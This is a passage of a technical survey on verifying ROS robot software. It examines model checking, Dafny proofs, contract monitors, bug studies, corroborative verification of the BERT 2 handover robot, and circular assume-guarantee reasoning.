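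AS2FM's models include topics, services, actions and timers, but the paper doesn't describe how to represent the executor's rounds or the execution times of callbacks. Queues are also simpler than in ROS. In the published translation, each type of event has a small state machine that records whether an event is waiting. The sender can't send another event of that type until the receiver has taken the first, so messages never overwrite each other. The model therefore can't represent a case where a full queue on the real robot drops the message that the block has fallen, which might keep the recovery routine from starting.

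## From verified model to running code

A proof or a model check applies to a description of the robot, and someone still has to show that the running software matches the description. On a ROS robot, the match can fail in several places:

- System model: engineers leave out some nodes and merge others. The nuclear rover's Navigation node combines a path planner with a wheel velocity controller, so no contract covers the messages between those two programs.
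- Hand translation: a programmer rewrites a verified model in Python or C++, or models existing code after the fact, as with the debris-grasping arm. Either way, no tool compares the two versions.
- Message fields: someone decides which field of a ROS message stands for which variable in the logic.
- Library code: engineers usually trust ROS itself, the operating system and popular packages such as move_base without verifying them.
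- Configuration: topic names, namespaces and parameters sit in settings files that few models include. If someone changed move_base's goal tolerance from 25 cm to 1 m, the rover could stop far from a waypoint and report that it had arrived, although no code had changed.

The rules for message fields show how informal the connection can be. Luckcuck and colleagues match a single value to a variable of the same type, and a text string to a member of a set such as {red, orange, green}. If the variable is a function, the message's fields fill its parameters. When the message has too many fields, the rule picks those with the right types, in the order they appear. For example, the message about the current waypoint has two coordinates and a whole-number ID, and the function needs two real numbers, so the rule takes the coordinates. If a later version of the message listed y before x, the rule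 would silently swap them, because both are real numbers. No tool checks that the software follows these rules.

### A verified stop function beside unverified navigation

*Safe-ROS*, published by a University of Manchester group in November 2025, describes an architecture for robots whose everyday software is mostly unverified. One subsystem drives the robot with standard ROS packages, and a separate safety subsystem watches for hazards and can override the first. The idea comes from nuclear and chemical plants, where a "safety instrumented function" is a dedicated mechanism that responds to dangerous conditions.

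The researchers implemented one such function on an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot, for inspection rounds in a nuclear store. The robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. Three programs do this:

1. A Java program reads the laser scan. If the smallest distance is below 0.05 m, it gives the agent the belief too_close.
2. A Gwendolen agent has a single plan, triggered by that belief. It orders a stop and then records the belief stopped.
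3. A Python node called cmd_vel_interceptor receives move_base's velocity commands and passes them on to the wheels. After a stop message, it replaces them with zero.

The researchers checked the agent with AJPF, proved properties of a Dafny model of the Python node, and tested everything together. They did not verify the Java program.

The AJPF property is that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that it has stopped. "Eventually" replaces the requirement's "immediately" because AJPF cannot express deadlines. The agent's plan adds the belief `stopped` right after giving the order to stop, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

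A more basic problem is that the property may hold vacuously, because the agent may never believe that an obstacle is close. For the check, the researchers replaced ROS with an artificial environment that supplies beliefs at random. The published excerpt of this environment supplies only stopped, not too_close, though another part of the program may supply too_close.

The Dafny model of the Python node leaves out ROS's publishers and subscribers. Dafny proved that if someone has requested a stop, any incoming velocity command comes out as zero, and that otherwise it comes out unchanged. The model differs from the running node, or from the description of it, in at least three ways:

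- In the model, a stop message only sets a flag, and a zero command goes out when the next command arrives from move_base. The researchers state the verified property as covering "current and new velocity commands", but the proof covers only new ones. If move_base has crashed, there is no new command to replace.
- The model's velocity consists of three whole numbers. A ROS velocity message has six floating-point numbers, three for movement and three for rotation.
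- According to the description, normal driving resumes when stop signals no longer arrive. In the model, the flag stays set until an explicit "false" message clears it, and the published Java excerpt sends only "true". So either the robot stays stopped, or the full software does something that the excerpts don't show.

The Dafny proof also can't guarantee that the node is connected properly. move_base publishes velocity commands on the usual topic, /cmd_vel. If the wheels took commands directly from that topic, the commands would bypass the interceptor, and the proof would still be correct.

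The 5 cm limit needs its own justification. With the 1 m/s² brakes of the earlier wall example, a robot can stop within 5 cm only from 0.32 m/s or less, even if it reacts instantly. If it takes 0.1 s to react, the maximum speed is 0.23 m/s. The Java excerpt compares the scanner's reading directly with 0.05 m, but a scanner measures distance from itself. If the scanner sits 20 cm behind the front bumper and no earlier step corrects for this, an obstacle would hit the bumper before the reading fell below 5 cm.

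The tests covered the connections between the programs. In Gazebo, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its starting position. The safety subsystem stopped the robot so often that the researchers adjusted move_base to keep it farther from obstacles, but the subsystem still intervened several times. In a laboratory, they placed cones and barrels away from their mapped positions and moved some of them while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case, but the paper does not give the number of trials, the speeds or the stopping distances.

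The two subsystems shared a laser scanner and a computer, so a faulty scanner could blind both. The researchers present separate hardware as a goal and plan to inject faults in future tests. They also note that stopping is not always safe, for example next to a hazard. They acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do what the current agent does, so the case for an agent depends on future functions such as guiding the robot back to the door.

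### What breaks in ROS software

*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how robot software fails when its parts interact. It covers ten large open-source ROS projects, including Navigation2, the ROS 2 successor to move_base, and MoveIt2, which plans the movements of robotic arms. Chen and colleagues searched the projects' 1,402 closed bug reports for keywords such as "topic" and "callback", confirmed 364 interaction bugs by hand, and studied 121 of them, chosen at random.

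Of the 121 bugs, 83 involved communication within the ROS system, 18 involved hardware, and 20 involved the robot's surroundings. The table breaks down the communication bugs further. Its last column is a judgement based on the bug descriptions, since nobody has run these checks on the 121 bugs.

| Cause | Bugs | Share | Check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong names or namespaces, missing or misconfigured nodes and connections | 23 | 19% | Static analysis of the ROS graph |
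| Mishandled parameters | 7 | 6% | Tests with different settings |
| Mishandled states, such as an action goal's | 7 | 6% | CSP or RoboChart model |
| Missing synchronisation | 12 | 10% | Model that includes individual callbacks |
| Misused executor | 11 | 9% | Timing model that includes the executor |
| Wrong or missing message fields | 17 | 14% | Contract monitor |
| Other communication bugs | 6 | 5% | Depends on the bug |
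| Hardware | 18 | 15% | Resource contract, for some |
| Surroundings | 20 | 17% | Motion monitor or simulation, for some |

The largest group is the hardest for the ROS contracts to catch. Suppose a laser scanner's node publishes to a topic called laser_scan, while the mapping node listens to one called scan. The inference rules assume that one node's output is the next node's input, and this bug breaks that assumption. A monitor on the scan topic would also miss the bug, because it checks only messages that arrive, and none do.

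Contracts are better at catching errors in message fields. In one bug, a camera driver left out the height of a detected object's bounding box. A monitor checking the guarantee that every box has a positive height would have caught the bug, provided that someone had thought to write that guarantee.

Some bugs were in the kind of code that verification teams assume is correct. In Navigation2's localisation node, one callback released the memory of an old map while another was still reading it, and the node crashed. The nuclear rover's Localisation uses the ROS 1 version of the same package, and the code review findings that Luckcuck and colleagues report concern the position estimate, not how callbacks share memory. Navigation2 accounts for 33 of the 121 bugs, but this doesn't make it worse than the other projects, because widely used projects also attract more reports.

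A proof about an algorithm can also hold when the algorithm's inputs are wrong. In one MoveIt2 bug, an obstacle's shape was never added to the planner's model of the scene, so the robot could collide with the obstacle. The Event-B proof that the grid rover's plans contain no obstacle cells would still hold in such a case, because the missing obstacle's cells would not be in the obstacle set.

Chen and colleagues could determine the consequences of 86 bugs. Software crashes were the most common, with 27 cases, and in seven cases the robot failed to end an action properly. In one Navigation2 report, a request to cancel a trip crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle. The Dafny model in *Safe-ROS* doesn't cover this situation. In the model, the interceptor would receive the stop message but send nothing to the wheels, because the crashed module sends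 no more commands.

The shares in the table are not failure rates for robots in use. Chen and colleagues included only closed bugs with a clear description and a published fix, all from popular projects. Their keywords probably also favoured communication bugs over those that show up only in the robot's movements.

### Contracts for connecting and upgrading modules

*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults that appear when modules are connected or upgraded. An embodied capability module (ECM) is a packaged robot skill, such as navigation or grasping. Each module comes with a file that describes its data types, units, coordinate frames, behavioural assumptions, hardware and computing requirements, permissions, failure recovery and version compatibility.

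If a new version of a grasping module took the same inputs but needed a graphics processor, ROS's type checks would find no difference. A checker that reads the contract would reject the upgrade on a robot without a graphics processor. Unlike RCL contracts, these contracts do not cover whether a module computes the right result, and the check relies on developers having filled them in truthfully.

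Qin and colleagues tested the checker on bugs that other people had documented. They reconstructed each module's contract from its published interface and counted a bug as caught only if the checker rejected the combination for the right reason. It caught 10 of 32 bugs (31%) from ROBUST, a collection of reproduced ROS 1 bugs, and 10 of 16 (62%) from a set of ROS 2 bugs. The strongest existing checks, which compare message types, quality-of-service settings or version numbers, caught at most 19% of either set.

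| Part of the contract | ROS 1 bugs caught | ROS 2 bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Data types, units and frames | 4 of 14 | 0 of 5 |
| Behavioural assumptions | 0 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Resources | – | 2 of 4 |
| Recovery | – | 0 of 2 |
| Version | 6 of 18 | 5 of 7 |

The rows add up to more than 32 and 16 bugs, so some bugs must be counted under more than one heading. The clearest gain is in resources, where the other checks caught nothing. In one of these bugs, several nodes published velocity commands to /cmd_vel, which ROS allows even though the wheels can follow only one command at a time. The behavioural part added nothing to what ROS 2 already does, because all three bugs it caught were mismatched quality-of-service settings.

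The success rate depends on which bugs are counted. ROBUST contains 221 bugs, of which Qin and colleagues classified 92 as relevant to integration. They then excluded build errors, logic errors and firmware bugs, along with a few bugs that an interface description couldn't reveal, which left 32. The 10 successes are 31% of those 32, 11% of the 92 and 5% of all 221. The excluded bugs include three with wrong topic names or connections, the most common kind in Chen and colleagues' study.

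The researchers fixed the checker before they reconstructed the contracts, to avoid tuning it to the answers. They later removed a rule for version changes because it was unreliable, which lowered their score. Independent annotators who examined the interfaces without the bug reports reproduced the conflicts over resources, behaviour and data types. The checker raised no false alarms on 16 repaired versions of the ROS 2 bugs. This is limited evidence, because each repair removed the mismatch that the checker looks for. Running it on many working robots would be a better test.

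### Generating code and extracting models

Code generation removes the need to translate the model by hand. RoboTool generates C++ from RoboChart's state machines and controllers. But according to Luckcuck and colleagues, it does not yet deploy the code in ROS automatically, so a programmer has to write the node around it, including the topics, callbacks and settings. Many of the bugs in the table occur in these parts. VeriPhy carries a proof down to machine code, but only for a controller and its monitors.

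Static analysis works in the other direction, from existing software to a model. HAROS is a framework for checking the quality of ROS software, and one extension verifies properties of the whole system's message traffic without running the robot. The developer writes a property in a small specification language, the tool translates it into first-order temporal logic, and the analyser Electrum checks it. For example, the property could be that the rover receives a stop command only after some node has reported a danger. Unlike the method of Luckcuck and colleagues, the extension doesn't build its result up from separately verified nodes, and it doesn't cover the running system.

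Other static tools look for particular faults. ROSDiscover finds publishers without a subscriber and subscribers without a publisher, so it would reveal the mismatch between laser_scan and scan. Chen and colleagues note that it misses wrong connections that leave nothing unmatched, for example if another node happens to publish on scan. Qin and colleagues report that PhysFrame, which checks coordinate frames, found 190 inconsistencies in 180 public ROS projects. Static tools find such faults with little effort, and neither a proof about a single node nor a contract that gives a position as two real numbers would reveal them.

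### How VANDA turns a guarantee into a monitor

A monitor avoids the model's simplifications differently, by checking the messages the robot actually sends. The VANDA tool builds one monitor for each RCL contract. It extracts the node's name, topics and guarantees from the contract and writes two files for ROSMonitoring. One lists the topics to watch and their message types. The other contains the guarantees in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes allowed sequences of events. The monitor node passes each message it receives to an "oracle", a program that compares it with the RML formula. If the oracle finds a violation, the monitor publishes an error message.

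In RML, an event pattern matches any message that contains the listed fields and values. VANDA rewrites an implication "if a, then b" as "not a, or b". For the Agent's guarantee to inspect a waypoint that it has reached but not yet inspected, the published result is, slightly simplified,

{let x, y, i; ¬at(x, y) ∨ ¬wayP(x, y, i) ∨ inspected(i) ∨ command(inspect, i)}*

In words, the rover is not at (x, y), or (x, y) is not waypoint i, or the rover has inspected i, or the command is to inspect i. The star means that the condition must hold for each message in turn.

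The variables may be a weak point. The guarantee begins with "for all x, y and i", but in Luckcuck and colleagues' translation rules, "let" means "there exists". If it means the same here, every message satisfies the formula, since there is always some point where the rover isn't. Whether this happens depends on how RML handles variables in negated patterns. A test with a deliberately broken Agent would show whether it does, like the test in which the debris-removal team weakened the gripper.

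The printed formula for moving on to the next waypoint omits the condition that the rover has already inspected the current one. Read literally, it requires the rover to move on as soon as it reaches a green waypoint, when the contract requires an inspection. It also omits the option of returning to the door after the last waypoint. These may be errors in the printed listing rather than in VANDA, but they show that an automatic translation needs checking too.

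### Why the monitors check only guarantees

VANDA does not monitor assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that doing so would be redundant when guarantees are monitored, because the inference rules already show that each node's assumption follows from the guarantees of the nodes that feed it. They add that omitting these checks reduces overhead, but acknowledge that the redundancy argument doesn't apply to assumptions about the physical environment, such as a non-negative radiation reading.

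A monitor can also report a violation by the wrong node, because the Radiation Sensor's contract allows any status while the rover is driving. Suppose a typing error makes the sensor node send the status "amber" during a drive. The Agent's monitor treats an unknown status as dangerous and requires the rover to head for the door. The Agent doesn't recognise "amber" and carries on, so the monitor reports a violation by the Agent, and an engineer would look for the fault in the wrong program. Drona, a toolchain for programming robots, takes the opposite approach and checks at runtime whether design-time assumptions hold, but its monitors need a separate specification.

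### Instrumentation and overhead

A monitor can check only what the robot publishes. The Agent did not publish some information, such as its belief about which waypoint the rover had reached, so the team added code to publish this on a ROS topic. The Agent's monitor reads all its data from a single topic, Snapshot. If the Agent wrongly believes it is at waypoint 5, the monitor uses waypoint 5 too. Likewise, if the command in Snapshot ever differed from the one move_base receives, the monitor would check the wrong one.

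The team measured how long the rover took to reach each waypoint and return to the door, with and without monitors, averaged over 30 runs in which it turned back at waypoint 7. The monitors made a negligible difference, but the rover spent most of that time driving, so a delay of a few milliseconds per message would hardly show. The experiment does not isolate the delay to each message, which matters more than the total time for a robot that has to brake before a wall.

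### Observing and enforcing

The Agent's monitor only logs what it receives and reports violations. Luckcuck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ROSMonitoring added almost no overhead when it detected failures without enforcing correct behaviour. An enforcing monitor has to hold each message until it has checked it.

RoboSC generates a supervisory controller, an extra ROS node that enforces requirements on the other nodes. An engineer supplies the requirements and describes the other nodes as state machines whose transitions are triggered by messages. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, adding the controller increased the average time of a controller cycle by about 957%, or 33.5 microseconds. This implies a rise from about 3.5 to 37 microseconds, a small delay compared with callbacks that take milliseconds.

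SOTER is a programming framework with its own language for writing a robot's reactive software. It supports systematic testing and runtime assurance, which generally means having a trusted fallback controller, like the one in ModelPlex. ROSMonitoring is easier to add to a finished robot because engineers don't have to rewrite its software.

Mistakes in a specification also do more harm once a monitor enforces it. If the Agent's monitor only logs, the faulty formula for moving on could at worst cause false alarms in the log. If the monitor blocked commands, the same formula could prevent the rover from inspecting anything. An enforcing node can also crash. In *Safe-ROS*, every velocity command passes through the interceptor, so if that node crashed, the wheels would receive no commands. Whether the robot then stopped or kept its last speed would depend on the wheel controller, which neither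 the AJPF check nor the Dafny proof covers.

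## Checking proof, simulation and physical trials against each other

In the studies described so far, each method usually checked a different requirement, so the results could rarely contradict each other. In corroborative verification, engineers check the same requirement with several methods. If the results disagree, the engineers revise the models until the results agree or they can explain the difference.

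Webster, Western and colleagues developed this approach on BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that hands objects to people, in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016; journal version 2020). They combined model checking in PRISM, simulation in Gazebo and physical trials. PRISM checks every run of its model, but that model is the least realistic of the three methods. Physical trials are the most realistic but cover the fewest situations, because they are slow and expensive and some situations are unsafe to test. The simulation falls between the two in realism and coverage, and it runs the robot's own control code.

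When two results differ, the cause may be an inaccurate model of the robot, a poor translation of the requirement, or a fault in a tool. The BERT 2 study contains examples of the first two.

### Three answers to one question

The robot BERT 2 picks up an object, holds it out and says that it is ready. It then checks whether the person is looking at the object, pulling on it and touching it. If all three are true, it opens its hand. Otherwise, it eventually ends the attempt. Webster and colleagues required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

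The first PRISM model had nine modules, covering the person, the robot, its sensors and the passing of time. The modelled person always looked, pulled and touched correctly. The team had no data on the sensors, so they assumed each one was right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%.

In simulation, the robot sometimes dropped the object, which the PRISM model did not include. The simulation's monitor would not have detected these drops, because it began checking only after the sensors had detected that the person was ready. The team rewrote the monitor to start when the robot grasps the object, and counted 80 successes in 100 runs.

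The simulated robot dropped the object in about 20% of runs, so the team had the physical robot grasp and carry an object 100 times. It dropped the object three times. Ten volunteers then each practised handovers until they succeeded three times in a row, and attempted ten more. Of these 100 attempts, 88 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two, failed to detect the person's pull in seven, and failed to detect the person's hand in three.

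### Finding the error in the PRISM model

Webster and colleagues used these results to tune the simulator, giving it more realistic masses, materials and joint limits. They also made the simulated tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1 newton by trial and error. The tuned simulator produced 439 successes in 500 runs.

Putting the sensor failure rates from the trials into the PRISM model made almost no difference. The model let the sensors take new readings until the robot timed out after 100 seconds, and it applied the failure rate to each reading. With the original guesses, all three sensors are right in one round with probability 0.95³ = 85.7%. If the rounds are independent, the chance that six in a row fail is about eight in a million.

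But the trials gave rates per handover, not per reading. The seven pull failures, for example, were out of the 98 handovers in which the robot kept its grip. Webster and colleagues traced these failures to people pulling more gently than usual, and someone who pulls too gently may well keep doing so, in which case repeated readings would produce the same error.

In the revised model, each sensor produces one result per handover. This way, even the original guess of 95% would have given a success rate of 85.7%, close to the trial result. Misusing the rates was therefore a much bigger problem than guessing them inaccurately.

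| Evidence | What changed | Successful handovers |
|---|---|---|
| First PRISM model | – | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | – | 80 of 100 |
| Physical trials | – | 88 of 100 |
| Tuned simulation | Adjusted to the trials | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| PRISM | Sensor failure rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| PRISM | One result per sensor per handover | 90.0% |
| PRISM | Grip failures (2%) | 88.2% |
| PRISM | Software crashes (0.2%) | 88.0% |

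The last figure is easy to reproduce by hand:

0.9286 × 0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The factors are the probabilities that the robot detects the pull, detects the hand, keeps its grip and doesn't crash. The trials recorded no failures in detecting the person's gaze, so the gaze factor is 1.

### A crash that only simulation revealed

The software crash occurred in one of the 500 tuned simulations, when a motion-planning server did not respond in time and the control code had no way to handle the delay. If the crash rate is 1 in 500, there is an 82% chance that 100 physical trials would include no crashes. The PRISM model couldn't have revealed the crash because nobody had thought to include it in the model.

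The 500 runs took 69 seconds each, about ten hours in total. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the crash might never happen on the physical robot, since the simulator puts a different load on the computer. They kept the crash in the PRISM model as a precaution. One crash in 500 runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the 0.2% crash rate is a rough estimate.

### Why the final agreement is weaker than it looks

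Webster and colleagues argue that agreement between the methods gives more confidence in the trial result. But they had used the trial results to revise the simulation and the PRISM model. If the volunteers had succeeded only 70 times, the same procedure would have brought both close to 70%.

The PRISM model agrees with the trials mostly because its failure rates come from them. Of the 100 trials, two failed because of the grip, and ten of the other 98 because of a sensor. The model multiplies the corresponding success rates, so its result has to be close to 88%. Before the crash rate is included, the result is 88.2%, because the model allows both sensors to fail in the same handover, which never happened in the trials. The crash rate lowers it to 88.0%, but no trial crashed, so the match to the first decimal place is a coincidence.

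The agreement supports the structure of the model, because correct sensor rates alone do not guarantee a match. The old structure produced 99.9995% from the same rates. In the revised model, the listed failures, each counted once per handover, are enough to account for the trial result.

Webster and colleagues point out that the simulator's overall rate also looks more accurate than its rates for individual failures. The hand sensor failed in 4.2% of simulated handovers and 3.1% of physical ones, whereas grip and pull failures were slightly less common in simulation. The team had applied the 3.1% to individual readings, so the higher sensor failure rate in simulation may come from the same confusion that affected the PRISM model. The difference could also be chance, since the simulation had 21 sensor failures where about 15 would be expected.

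The article averages the three final figures and reports 87.9% ± 0.1%. This range shows how closely the team matched the models to the trials, not the uncertainty in the robot's success rate. Counting the three figures as separate measurements in a safety case would overstate the evidence.

### What 88 successes in 100 trials support

Webster and colleagues mention the modified Wald method as a way to calculate the uncertainty from a limited number of tests. For x successes in n trials, the 95% confidence interval is

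p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/m), with m = n + 3.84 and p = (x + 1.92)/m

For 88 successes in 100 trials, m is 103.84 and p is 0.866, so the interval runs from about 80% to 93%. The robot clearly meets the 60% requirement but probably misses the 95% one. If its true success rate were 95%, it would fail 12 or more of 100 trials only about 0.4% of the time.

This calculation treats the 100 trials as independent, but they came from only ten people. The volunteers succeeded 9, 10, 8, 7, 9, 10, 10, 6, 9 and 10 times, so two of them accounted for seven of the 12 failures. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of robotics experience or of the order of the trials. Neither test shows whether success rates differ between people for other reasons, such as how gently they pull.

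If each person counts as one observation, the average is 8.8 successes out of ten, with a rough 95% interval from 78% to 98%. The interval includes the factory requirement of 95%, so the trials don't rule out that the robot would meet it with a larger group of users. The trials still support the claim that the robot meets the 60% requirement, since even the least successful volunteer managed six out of ten.

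The volunteers also differed from typical factory workers. Eight of the ten were robotics researchers, students or entrepreneurs, and all of them had clear instructions and wanted the handover to succeed. The estimate could be too high for people who are tired or distracted.

### Requirements on which the methods still disagreed

Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements without trying to make the results agree. The table gives the number of tests that satisfied each requirement out of those that produced a verdict.

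| Requirement | Physical trials | Simulation | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. No handover if the person isn't ready | No cases | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| 3. Handover if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| 4. Decision within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | – |
| 5. Robot releases, refuses or times out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| 6. Hand doesn't close when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
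| 7. Robot starts at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 8. Hand moves slowly within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | No cases | Not modelled |

The results for requirement 3 disagree because of how the requirement was translated into the simulation's monitor. The monitor counted a person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so it could not record a violation when a sensor missed a ready person.

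Requirement 2 has a more serious problem, because none of the three methods tested it with a person who wasn't ready. The 53 simulated cases were apparently handovers in which a sensor failed to detect that the person was ready. The robot could drop the object by letting go too early, and the two perfect scores provide almost no evidence that it avoids this.

Requirements 7 and 8 are a better test of the simulator than the handover rate, because the team did not tune the simulator to match them. Both the simulations and the trials showed that the robot sometimes moves too fast when it resets, but this happened in 13% of simulations and 20% of trials. (The article's text reports 78 violations in the trials, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures.) The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, whereas this happened in most of the trials.

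Webster and colleagues suggest that when engineers can't make the methods agree, they could use the lowest result. For instance, if three methods estimate reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, all three support a reliability of at least 92%. This is too optimistic if the estimates are uncertain. If the 92% came from 100 trials, the true rate could be as low as 85%. All the methods could also miss the same kind of failure, as they would have here if nobody had noticed the robot dropping objects.

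### What would count as independent confirmation

Calibration means adjusting a model until it matches the available data. It does not validate the model, because it does not test the final version against independent data, according to a summary of US guidance on computer models for medical devices by RegDesk, a provider of regulatory software. New UN rules on automated driving also require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

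Engineers could validate the PRISM model by calibrating it on some people and predicting the results for others. The published results allow a rough version of this test. In 50 trials with the first five volunteers, the robot lost its grip twice, missed the pull four times and missed the hand once. With these rates and the crash rate, the model predicts 86% success. Trials with the other five volunteers succeeded 45 times out of 50, or 90%.

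The prediction is compatible with the result, but the test is weak. The 95% interval for 45 successes in 50 trials runs from about 79% to 96%, so a model that predicted 80% or 95% would also have passed. Western, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019) published the data from the simulations and trials, so other researchers could split the results in more detail.

Changing the conditions would make the test harder. For example, engineers could use the simulator to predict how often the robot misses pulls of 2 newtons, record the prediction, and then ask new volunteers to pull with that force. Similar tests could use a heavier object or people who let go halfway through. If a prediction failed, the engineers could revise the model, but they would need new data to test the revision.

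They would also need enough trials. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that 20 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. By the same calculation, it takes 59 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

Even with separate data, two models can agree because they share a mistake. Trinh and colleagues conclude from their study of five robots on one map that model checking accurately predicts the system's actual behaviour. They didn't need to feed simulation results back into the model, so the agreement is more independent than for BERT 2. But they used the same 0.3 m stopping zone in the model and the simulation, so comparing them can't show whether that distance is enough for a physical robot.

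### Later uses of the approach

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, applied corroborative verification to five robots that collect items in a cloakroom. One requirement was that no robot enter a marked zone in front of the fire exit. The team ran 1,000 simple simulations, 10 detailed ones in Gazebo, and 5 trials with physical robots, each lasting 200 seconds. Their PRISM models used data from the simulations, so PRISM's results do not independently confirm those data.

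All the methods showed that the robots violate the requirement. This is unsurprising because the robots search by moving at random and do not respond to the zone's markings. The team had not used the physical trials to tune the simulator, so the trials were a real test of it. The amounts of time differed considerably.

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the fire-exit zone | 46 s | 73 s |
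| More than one robot in the buffer zone around it | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Five trials are too few to tell how much of this is chance, and the cameras tracking the physical robots sometimes lost track of them. Still, the gaps are much larger than the 0.2-percentage-point gap between BERT 2's trials and its tuned simulation.

*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) automates part of the calibration. Its method uses observations of the whole system to learn unknown probabilities in a model, such as a fruit-picking robot's chance of positioning itself correctly. A model fitted this way still needs to be checked against new data.

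### Simulation and reality for learned controllers

Researchers who train robots to handle objects have a similar problem, because testing each new policy (a learned controller) on a physical robot takes a long time. They often measure the success rates of several policies in simulation and in reality, then report the correlation between the two sets of rates, where 1 means the results lie on a rising straight line.

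Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated but still differ. In *DREAM* (2026), the correlations for two tasks were 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. Engineers can use such a simulator to tell which of two policies is better, but they can't use its success rate directly to check a requirement such as BERT 2's 95%.

The correlation also depends on which tasks the researchers include. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 when it adds three precision tasks. In one of these, the robot placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of physical attempts and in none of the simulated ones. In simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold after a failed attempt, and the policy could not recover.

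Some of these comparisons do not use new conditions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, but the starting positions for the tests came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. The correlations might be weaker for unfamiliar positions. According to *SimFoundry* (2026), a rival method improves its correlation by giving policies some extra training on its simulated data, so the policy tested differs slightly from the original.

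Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use physical trials to correct the simulator's results instead of tuning it until the averages match. They run some situations both in simulation and on the robot, and many more in simulation only. Their basic estimate is

success rate ≈ average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

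where the second average covers only the paired trials. If a simulator is consistently too pessimistic, this term corrects for it, and its variation contributes to the confidence interval.

The benefit of combining simulations with physical trials depends on whether the simulator and the robot fail in the same situations. Suppose the robot succeeds in 88 of 100 paired trials and the simulator in 80, and 10,000 more simulations are run. The physical trials alone give a margin of error of about ±6.4 percentage points on the robot's success rate. If the simulator fails every time the robot does, plus eight other times, adding the simulations shrinks the margin to ±5.4 points. If their failures are unrelated, the margin grows to about ±10 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. The BERT 2 study compared only overall rates, so the close match it found does not show whether the simulator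 and the robot failed in the same situations.

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials. For a policy whose simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, they needed over 25% fewer physical trials to get an interval as narrow as physical trials alone would give. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, they needed over 20% fewer. When they removed one of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and adding simulations no longer reduced the number of physical trials needed.

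## How correct components can make an unsafe robot

A robot can hit a barrel or stop with a flat battery even when every component satisfies its contract. This differs from the problem with the nuclear rover's Agent, whose printed contract no program could satisfy. In the six kinds of failure below, each contract makes sense by itself and each component satisfies its own, but the contracts fit together badly or leave out something the whole robot depends on.

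### Circular assumptions

Suppose node 1 guarantees x ≥ 0 if y ≥ 0, and node 2 guarantees y ≥ 0 if x ≥ 0. Together, these guarantees don't rule out negative values, because x = y = −1 makes both assumptions false. Two nodes that copy their input to their output would satisfy both contracts, and a −1 that entered the loop would stay there.

The standard way of combining two components avoids the problem by checking one of them without assumptions. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this rule for two communicating programs, M₁ and M₂. The engineer writes an assumption A describing what M₁ may expect from M₂, then shows that M₁ running with A satisfies the property P and that A allows everything M₂ can do. If M₁ and M₂ could break P together, A would allow M₂'s part of that run, so M₁ could also break P with A, which contradicts the first check. In the circular example, neither node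 can serve as M₂, because each depends on the other.

A delay can repair the circle. Let xₙ and yₙ be the values at step n, and strengthen the contracts to

x₀ ≥ 0, and if y₀, …, yₙ ≥ 0 then xₙ₊₁ ≥ 0

y₀ ≥ 0, and if x₀, …, xₙ ≥ 0 then yₙ₊₁ ≥ 0

Both values are non-negative at step 0. If they are non-negative up to step n, the contracts guarantee that they are non-negative at step n + 1, so by induction they are always non-negative.

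The starting values matter as much as the delay, since two nodes that copy each other and both start at −1 stay at −1. On a ROS robot, someone therefore has to check what value each node uses before its first message arrives. Only one of the two nodes needs a delay, but with no delay, each value depends on the other at the same step, and the induction fails.

Misra and Chandy used this kind of argument in 1981, proving circular rules sound by induction over time, according to *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper about verifying how computer networks choose routes. McMillan and others later used induction over the runs of particular kinds of state machine. The 2022 paper writes time explicitly into the assumptions, so nobody has to decide in advance which component comes first.

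Adding a delay doesn't repair circular contracts about what eventually happens. Suppose node 1 eventually sends a command if node 2 eventually sends a report, and node 2 eventually sends a report if node 1 eventually sends a command. Both contracts hold even if neither node ever sends anything. There is no first step at which something goes wrong, because after any number of steps the message might still come.

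Luckcuck and colleagues exclude circular contracts for now and mention existing research on automating circular reasoning as a possible way forward. A rule that covers only "always" properties would not be enough for their ROS contracts, because the guarantees all have the form ◇G ("eventually G").

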